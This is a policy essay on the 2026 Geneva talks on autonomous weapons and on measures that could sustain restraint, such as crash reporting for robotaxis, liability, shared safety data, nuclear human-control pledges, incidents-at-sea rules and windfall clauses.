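The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with very different proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines outside human control. Campaigners hoped for a protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines.

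Before the conference could discuss any of this, Russia refused to accept the agenda unless observers, such as humanitarian organisations, spoke only at the end of the session. No other state backed the demand, but the opening session had to adjourn.

Later that week Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and American officials said the need for human control of autonomous weapons had come up. The United States was still reluctant to accept a binding treaty in Geneva.

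Shortly before five in the morning on Saturday, 21 November, the parties compromised by agreeing to "elaborate" an instrument rather than "negotiate" one. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

As A News explains, the expert group will work in 2027 and 2028 on an instrument about how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. In 2028 the group is due to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The group will still have to work by consensus.

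This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for the elements of an instrument. The United States got two years instead of five, and supporters of a treaty got no promise that the result would be binding. The focus on applying humanitarian law may also favour states that want no new rules. It could make a ban on targeting people harder to include, because existing law allows armies to attack enemy soldiers.

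Reactions to the mandate were mixed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, though she acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Jamaica Gleaner, reports that campaigners called the mandate "watered-down" and that the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

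### How one state can block the rest

In the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a proposal passes only if no party objects. A single country can therefore block a treaty, even though campaigners counted more than 95 countries in favour of one at the Review Conference.

The consensus rule also weakens the proposals that do pass. Proposals can be ranked on a scale from 0, meaning that the talks end, to 10, meaning that states must finish a binding treaty within a year. Suppose most states want at least 8, but one would rather end the talks than accept anything above 3. A simple majority would pass 8, but under consensus the result cannot be higher than 3, however many states want more.

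A reluctant state may prefer a weak mandate to none, because other states could move the talks to another forum. In den Bosch warned in March that without agreement some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. Russia told the September meeting that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums would be counterproductive, and promised to help agree on a new mandate. The threat may help explain why Russia delayed the conference but eventually allowed a mandate.

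States can agree on binding law by consensus. The same convention produced the ban on blinding lasers and, in 2003, a protocol on unexploded munitions, though both required much less of armies than limits on autonomy would.

Article 8 of the convention gives supporters of a treaty a partial way around the consensus rule. As Stop Killer Robots explains, a majority of the parties can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. By August 2026, 66 parties were ready to negotiate, one more than the 65 needed. But some of them may not want to force a conference, and states would probably still insist on consensus to adopt the protocol, so a conference could end without a treaty.

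### Procedure, disagreement or advantage?

Procedural disputes have wasted some of the little time available. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. A year later, such disputes prevented the Review Conference from formally reviewing the convention. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while American delegates had sought a compromise. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president because the conference had excluded several non-member states from the negotiations.

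Procedure let a few states delay a treaty, and one possible reason they wanted to is that they sincerely disagree about human control. Suppose an officer orders a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a certain valley during the next hour. Some governments would call that enough control, since the officer has chosen the type of target, the place and the time. Others would want a person to approve each attack. If the drone finds no tanks and switches to trucks, the officer no longer controls what type of target it attacks. Norway regretted that the September text did not require human authorisation for such changes. The United States said the experts needed more time to decide when and how to review modified weapons.

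Governments also differ over how to make progress. Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that the public debate is framed as a choice between a treaty and failure, while officials privately consider a range of options. Some want comprehensive rules at once and fear that a modest agreement would prevent a better one. Others regard even non-binding guidance as a useful step. Blanchard thinks that states may agree on more than they realise, but accepts that their varied preferences could also make agreement harder.

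Disagreement over human control probably explains much of the slow progress before September 2026, but it explains what happened in November less convincingly. By then all the parties had accepted a text on human control, and the opponents still refused to promise that it would become binding. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and Israel obstructed the talks mainly because they opposed a binding instrument. The United States also offered voluntary rules in 2021 and 2026, which suggests that it objects less to discussing limits than to being legally bound by them.

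A wish to keep a military advantage would explain this well, but governments rarely admit to that motive, and fear could lead to the same behaviour. A government that expects its rivals to cheat may refuse a treaty to avoid falling behind, especially since a hidden autonomous mode is hard to detect. Offering a treaty with strong inspections that took effect only after all the main producers had joined could help distinguish the motives. A government that mainly feared cheating would have reason to consider it, while one that wanted to stay ahead would still refuse. The test would be imperfect, because a government might also refuse in order to protect its secrets from inspectors.

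Stop Killer Robots notes that some of the states ready to negotiate have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons, so military interest alone does not determine a government's position. These states may expect to gain more from limits on their rivals than they would lose from limits on themselves.

### A treaty without the main producers

Supporters of a treaty could proceed without waiting for Russia and the United States. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2022) describes two routes outside the CCW. Willing states could negotiate independently, as they did for the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, or start negotiations through the General Assembly, as they did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. A single opponent could not block either route, and the October vote suggests a majority in the Assembly would be easy to find.

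Both routes would probably produce stronger rules sooner. The negotiators could restore what the experts left out in September, including the ban on weapons that target people. The treaty would bar its members from buying or using the forbidden weapons. It could also bar companies in member countries from supplying parts, though this would achieve little unless important supplier countries joined.

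The main objection is that the countries whose armies are most likely to use these weapons would not join such a treaty. Singapore told the September meeting that an agreement without the states that have significant capabilities could hardly be effective. The nuclear ban is a discouraging precedent, since none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined it. Russia's neighbours might also stay out, since five of them have just left the landmine treaty.

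Some supporters of a treaty are also reluctant to leave the CCW. South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate but warned that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen divisions. India and South Korea raised similar concerns about competing sets of rules. Starting separate talks early could therefore lose some of the countries now counted in the majority.

A treaty among willing states makes more sense as a way to protect civilians and discourage the spread of autonomous weapons than as a way to end an arms race. It could keep many smaller armies from acquiring the worst weapons, and might eventually pressure countries that had not joined. But it would not reassure Ukraine about Russia, or the United States about China, because Russia and China would not be bound by it. Only an agreement that included both sides could do that, and the CCW is currently the main forum in which all four countries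 discuss these weapons.

Willing states could prepare a treaty outside the CCW while the expert group continues its work until 2028. Opponents might then be more willing to compromise, because they could lose their influence over the rules if the group produced another weak result. They might also use the parallel effort as an excuse to stop cooperating. Waiting for the group to finish would avoid that risk, but it would give armies two more years to buy autonomous weapons and learn to depend on them, which may make them harder to give up.

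## Which measures could make restraint last?

Measures other than treaties can also restrain rivals. They can reduce what a rival gains by cheating, shorten the time before cheating is detected, ease the fear of falling behind, or soften the loss when someone else wins. Small changes can matter. In the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agreement survived a detection lag of up to six periods. If a penalty lowers the payoff for cheating from 5 to 4, the agreement survives a lag of up to ten.

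### Crash reports and permits

Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes in which a self-driving system or Level 2 driver assistance was on at impact or in the 30 seconds before. Under its older rules, the agency received reports only once a quarter and only when someone alleged a defect, and the reports did not identify cars that had such systems. NHTSA eased the order in June 2025.

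| Type of crash | Deadline before June 2025 | Deadline since |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | One day | Five days |
| Airbag goes off | Five days | Five days |
| Car needs towing | Five days | Five days, for self-driving systems only |
| Minor crash of a self-driving car | Monthly, for every crash | Monthly, mainly if damage exceeds $1,000 or the car hit something |

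NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) says companies had to keep staff on call at weekends to meet the one-day reporting deadline, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a late, incomplete or false report can bring a fine of up to $27,874 per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise was fined $1.5 million, far below that maximum.

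Compulsory reports shorten the detection lag. They could also remove a company's reason to rush, as in the stag hunt, if they showed that its rivals were being careful, but the order provides poor evidence of this. It does not collect the miles each fleet drives, and companies can ask NHTSA to keep their descriptions of crashes secret, as Tesla did. NHTSA can still read the descriptions and investigate, which is the order's main purpose, but competitors cannot tell who is cutting corners. Publishing mileage and crash descriptions would help, and Waymo has managed to compete with its descriptions public.

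Reports restrain companies only if a regulator can act on them. When the regulator can suspend a company's permit, the company has less to gain from cheating, because if caught it loses the market it hurried to enter, as Cruise did in California. Federal regulators have begun to attach conditions too. In July 2026 NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years under a new oversight structure, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Three weeks earlier the agency had warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. A company that must reapply in two years has a reason to fix such problems.

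Large companies may become hard to suspend because hundreds of thousands of people depend on their cars each week. A regulator can impose a partial ban instead, as California did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo from freeways but let its city service continue.

### Liability and outside audits

Liability also makes carelessness less profitable, and it needs no inspectors, because injured people and their lawyers do the investigating. It deters a start-up least when the company will close anyway if it loses the race. Suppose such a company has $50 million and skips a test that would have prevented $200 million in damage. It can lose only its $50 million, so others bear three quarters of the harm. Compulsory insurance reduces this problem if the cover is large enough and insurers charge careless companies more. But crashes are too rare for insurers to learn quickly which companies are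 careless.

They could find out sooner from an independent audit. NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which companies would accept outside assessors and disclose more data in exchange for possible exemptions from vehicle standards. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew the plan in June 2026 because it expected few companies to join. A carmakers' association had warned that for most applicants the paperwork would outweigh the benefits. The National Safety Council, a non-profit group, wanted the programme to be compulsory.

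The council's position makes more sense if the aim is to stop a race to the bottom, because a careless company can stay out of a voluntary programme while its careful rivals pay for assessors. A compulsory audit can still fail if the company chooses and pays an auditor who wants to be hired again. The regulator could avoid that by assigning the auditors and charging the companies. In July 2026 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for something close to this: mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing. He also asked for looser limits on deployment.

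### What airlines share

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake in the same place, and all 92 people on board died.

The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and cannot punish them. The US aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days, though this does not cover crashes or crimes. Since 2007 airlines have also pooled flight data with company names removed.

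Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airline killed more than one person. Better aircraft and training contributed to that record, so nobody can say how much the shared data helped. The record ended when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that existing data contained more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners near that airport in just over three years, which shows that data helps only if someone looks for the pattern and acts on it.

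Robotaxi companies have more to lose by sharing than airlines do, because driving data is part of what they compete on. But they could share descriptions of dangerous situations and keep their software and recordings to themselves. Uber could have told its rivals that its software kept losing track of a woman pushing a bicycle, and Cruise could have told them that its car had failed to detect a person underneath it. Every company could then have tested for the same fault without falling behind.

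### Why states have no regulator

A national regulator can hold rival companies to a minimum standard by fining those that breach it. In the prisoner's dilemma about drones, accelerating always beat holding back by 1 point. If companies faced the same payoffs, a fine worth more than 1 point would make holding back the better choice, whatever the rival did. A regulator that catches only a quarter of breaches needs a fine of more than 4 points. Both companies then hold back and get 3 points each instead of 2, and neither is fined, so they have reason to welcome a regulator that treats them equally. If a company refuses to hand over its records, a court can order it to.

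Nobody can do this to the United States, Russia or China. Each has nuclear weapons and can veto action by the UN Security Council. If one of them breaks a limit, the others have to punish it themselves, at their own expense, by rearming or imposing sanctions. Inspectors can enter only if the government lets them in. A measure between such states lasts only while each finds it worthwhile.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

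In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made such a statement before.

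A government that thinks its rival's computers could launch missiles by themselves has a reason to automate its own forces or to strike early in a crisis. The promise to keep humans in charge of launches addresses that fear, and it requires little sacrifice because most leaders would want to make this decision themselves.

The promise also leaves a large gap, because it covers the decision to launch but not the warning system. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly showed an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a malfunction. A president who trusted such a false alarm and ordered a strike would still count as being in control under the statement.

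The governments with the strongest reasons to automate nuclear launch may be the least willing to promise not to. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz argues that a state confident its weapons would survive a first strike has little need for risky automation. A more vulnerable state, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may want an automatic trigger in case an attack kills its leaders. Autocrats who distrust their own officers may also prefer software that cannot disobey. In 2025, every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

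Nobody can check the 2024 promise from outside, though its defenders can argue that it gives officials on both sides a reason to reject proposals for more automation. Later American and Chinese promises are broader but vaguer. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this commitment. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has said which decisions count or how anyone would monitor them.

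The United States and China have also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) calls such steps confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and make an accidental war less likely without limiting anyone's weapons. The Soviet–American hotline of 1963 was one, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. The American–Chinese record is less encouraging. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and that the two sides made little use of it after agreeing to restore it in 2023. Defence officials from both countries met in early November 2026 to work on better crisis communication.

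### Declarations on military AI

Larger groups of states have made promises about military AI in general. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration, whose endorsers agree that armies should test their systems, review their legality and be able to switch them off. An early version also included human control over nuclear decisions, but the final one did not. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). None of the resulting documents is binding.

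| Document | States endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 at first, later 45 | No | No |

The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 names, including Britain, France, Germany, Ukraine, Pakistan and Türkiye, but not Russia, India or Israel. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that the text asks states to share information about how they oversee military AI only "where consistent with national security". RSIS notes that the declaration omits a binding agreement on nuclear decisions and a permanent forum for talks, though the summits' own expert commission had recommended both.

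Support from the United States, which wrote the Political Declaration, has also weakened. In December 2025, the United States voted with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi against a UN resolution on military AI that 167 states supported, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026).

A state can sign these documents without changing anything, so a signature should do little to reassure a rival. The documents may be more useful to armies that want to write their own rules but lack the experts to do it. There is little public evidence that signing has changed what any army buys or how it tests.

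### Rules for drones that meet

American and Soviet warships used to harass each other at sea, sometimes by steering into each other's path. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. They promised to give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, to report incidents through naval attachés, and to review the agreement together every year. In 1973 they added a ban on simulated attacks on each other's civilian ships.

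The number of incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first ten years, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). The yearly meetings also continued when relations were bad. The foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) recounts that in 1980 American officers went to Moscow to complain about an incident with one of their ships but declined the lavish social events. The agreement did not stop Soviet ships from ramming two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988. Horowitz thinks it reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly.

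The agreement also has a gap in its coverage of drones. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* points out that this would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

In a 2021 paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" to cover encounters such as two armed boats without crews meeting in disputed waters. Rules could require each boat to keep 500 metres away, show a light that signals its level of autonomy, and fire only if fired upon. Each navy could see whether the other's boat kept its distance, even though it couldn't see the boat's software. This avoids much of the difficulty of verifying human control. The light is the weakest part, because a navy could make it signal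 a false level of autonomy.

Horowitz and Scharre prefer rules that a state would hurt itself by breaking, like driving on the agreed side of the road. They concede that the United States and China signed agreements in 1998 and 2014 on encounters at sea and in the air, and that incidents continued. A country that harasses foreign ships to drive them away wants some risk of collision, so self-interest does not make it follow a rule against harassment. Rules for autonomous systems might still prevent encounters that neither side intended. War on the Rocks reports that scenario exercises suggest confidence-building measures may fail in a real crisis, so the rules would probably help least then.

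Few people have worked on the details of measures that could make restraint last. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop, funded through a $100,000 grant, on such measures for autonomous weapons. One participant believed that the group had spent more hours on the subject that day than everyone before them combined.

### Testing for one's own sake

An army has reasons to test its weapons even if its rival does not. Suppose it orders 10,000 drones at $5,000 each, and a hidden fault would disable a fifth of them. The fault would waste $10 million, so a $1 million trial that is sure to find it pays for itself if the chance of such a fault is above 10%. This calculation leaves out the soldiers who might die when their drones fail. Weapons can also endanger their own side directly, as when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

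The United States has required testing of autonomous weapons since 2012 without asking any rival to do the same. The rule has lasted through several changes of president, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's test office show how easily a government can weaken the oversight behind it.

The harm from delay can justify shorter trials in wartime, but it is a weak excuse for skipping them in peacetime. CNAS warns that promoting good testing abroad may make a rival's weapons more effective as well as safer. States could limit this risk by publishing how they organise tests without revealing the technical methods.

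An army acting in its own interest has less reason to look for faults that mainly hurt others. A drone that mistakes a bus for a truck may pass every trial its buyers care about. Armies will test for such mistakes only if a law requires it or their commanders care about civilians.

### Sharing the prize

A company that would share in a rival's success has less reason to cut corners to beat it. In a windfall clause, companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profit. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a promise to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. The winner gives a share τ of the prize to good causes. The variable *d* measures how much the companies mind, from 0 (they like the donation as much as winning) to 1 (they find it as bad as a disaster). The clause lowers enmity from *e* to

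*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*)

The table applies their formulas to two companies with *e* = 1, where the leader is 0.3 ahead and both know it.

| Share given away | *d* | Leader's safety level | Leader's average payoff | Second company's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

In the second row, the risk of disaster disappears and both companies are better off. In the third row, the race becomes a little safer, but the leader would refuse to sign at any share. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain from joining in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous. Their result depends on companies valuing the good causes, which is hard to expect of investors.

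The clause could take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that nobody gives up profits alone. Making the winner pay would be harder. OpenAI adopted a related idea in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A contract with competitors would be harder to abandon, because they could sue.

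Ordinary business deals can also lower enmity. Uber, which once saw self-driving cars as a threat to its survival, now earns money from rides in Waymo's cars. If rivals shared profits directly, though, competition authorities might object that the companies no longer had a reason to compete on price.

Armies cannot share their gains in this way. A company's profits are just as useful to it if a rival profits too, but an army's advantage is being stronger than its enemy, so sharing that advantage equally would destroy it. No court could make the victor keep a promise to share, either. States can share civilian benefits, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. Such benefits may persuade a country not to acquire a weapon, but they are less likely to satisfy one that fears an invasion.

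### Trust, inspection or neither

| Measure | Main effect | Must rivals trust each other? | Does someone have to inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reports, permits and audits | Faster detection, less gain from cheating | No | Yes, a regulator |
| Liability | Less gain from cheating | No | No, but courts must work |
| Shared safety data | Less fear of falling behind | Somewhat | No |
| Windfall clause | Smaller loss when a rival wins | Only if courts cannot enforce it | Only the accounts |
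| Nuclear statement, declarations | Less fear of the rival's machines | Yes | Nobody does |
| Rules for encounters | Less fear of the rival's machines | Little, if behaviour is visible | No |
| Testing one's own weapons | Fewer accidents | No | No |

Because companies share a government, they can rely on the measures in the first two rows. Rival states could begin with the last two, which need neither trust nor inspectors inside a rival's bases. Those measures would make accidents less likely, but they wouldn't limit how many autonomous weapons each state buys. Limits on the weapons themselves would do more to slow an arms race, but most would need the inspections that states have been least willing to accept.
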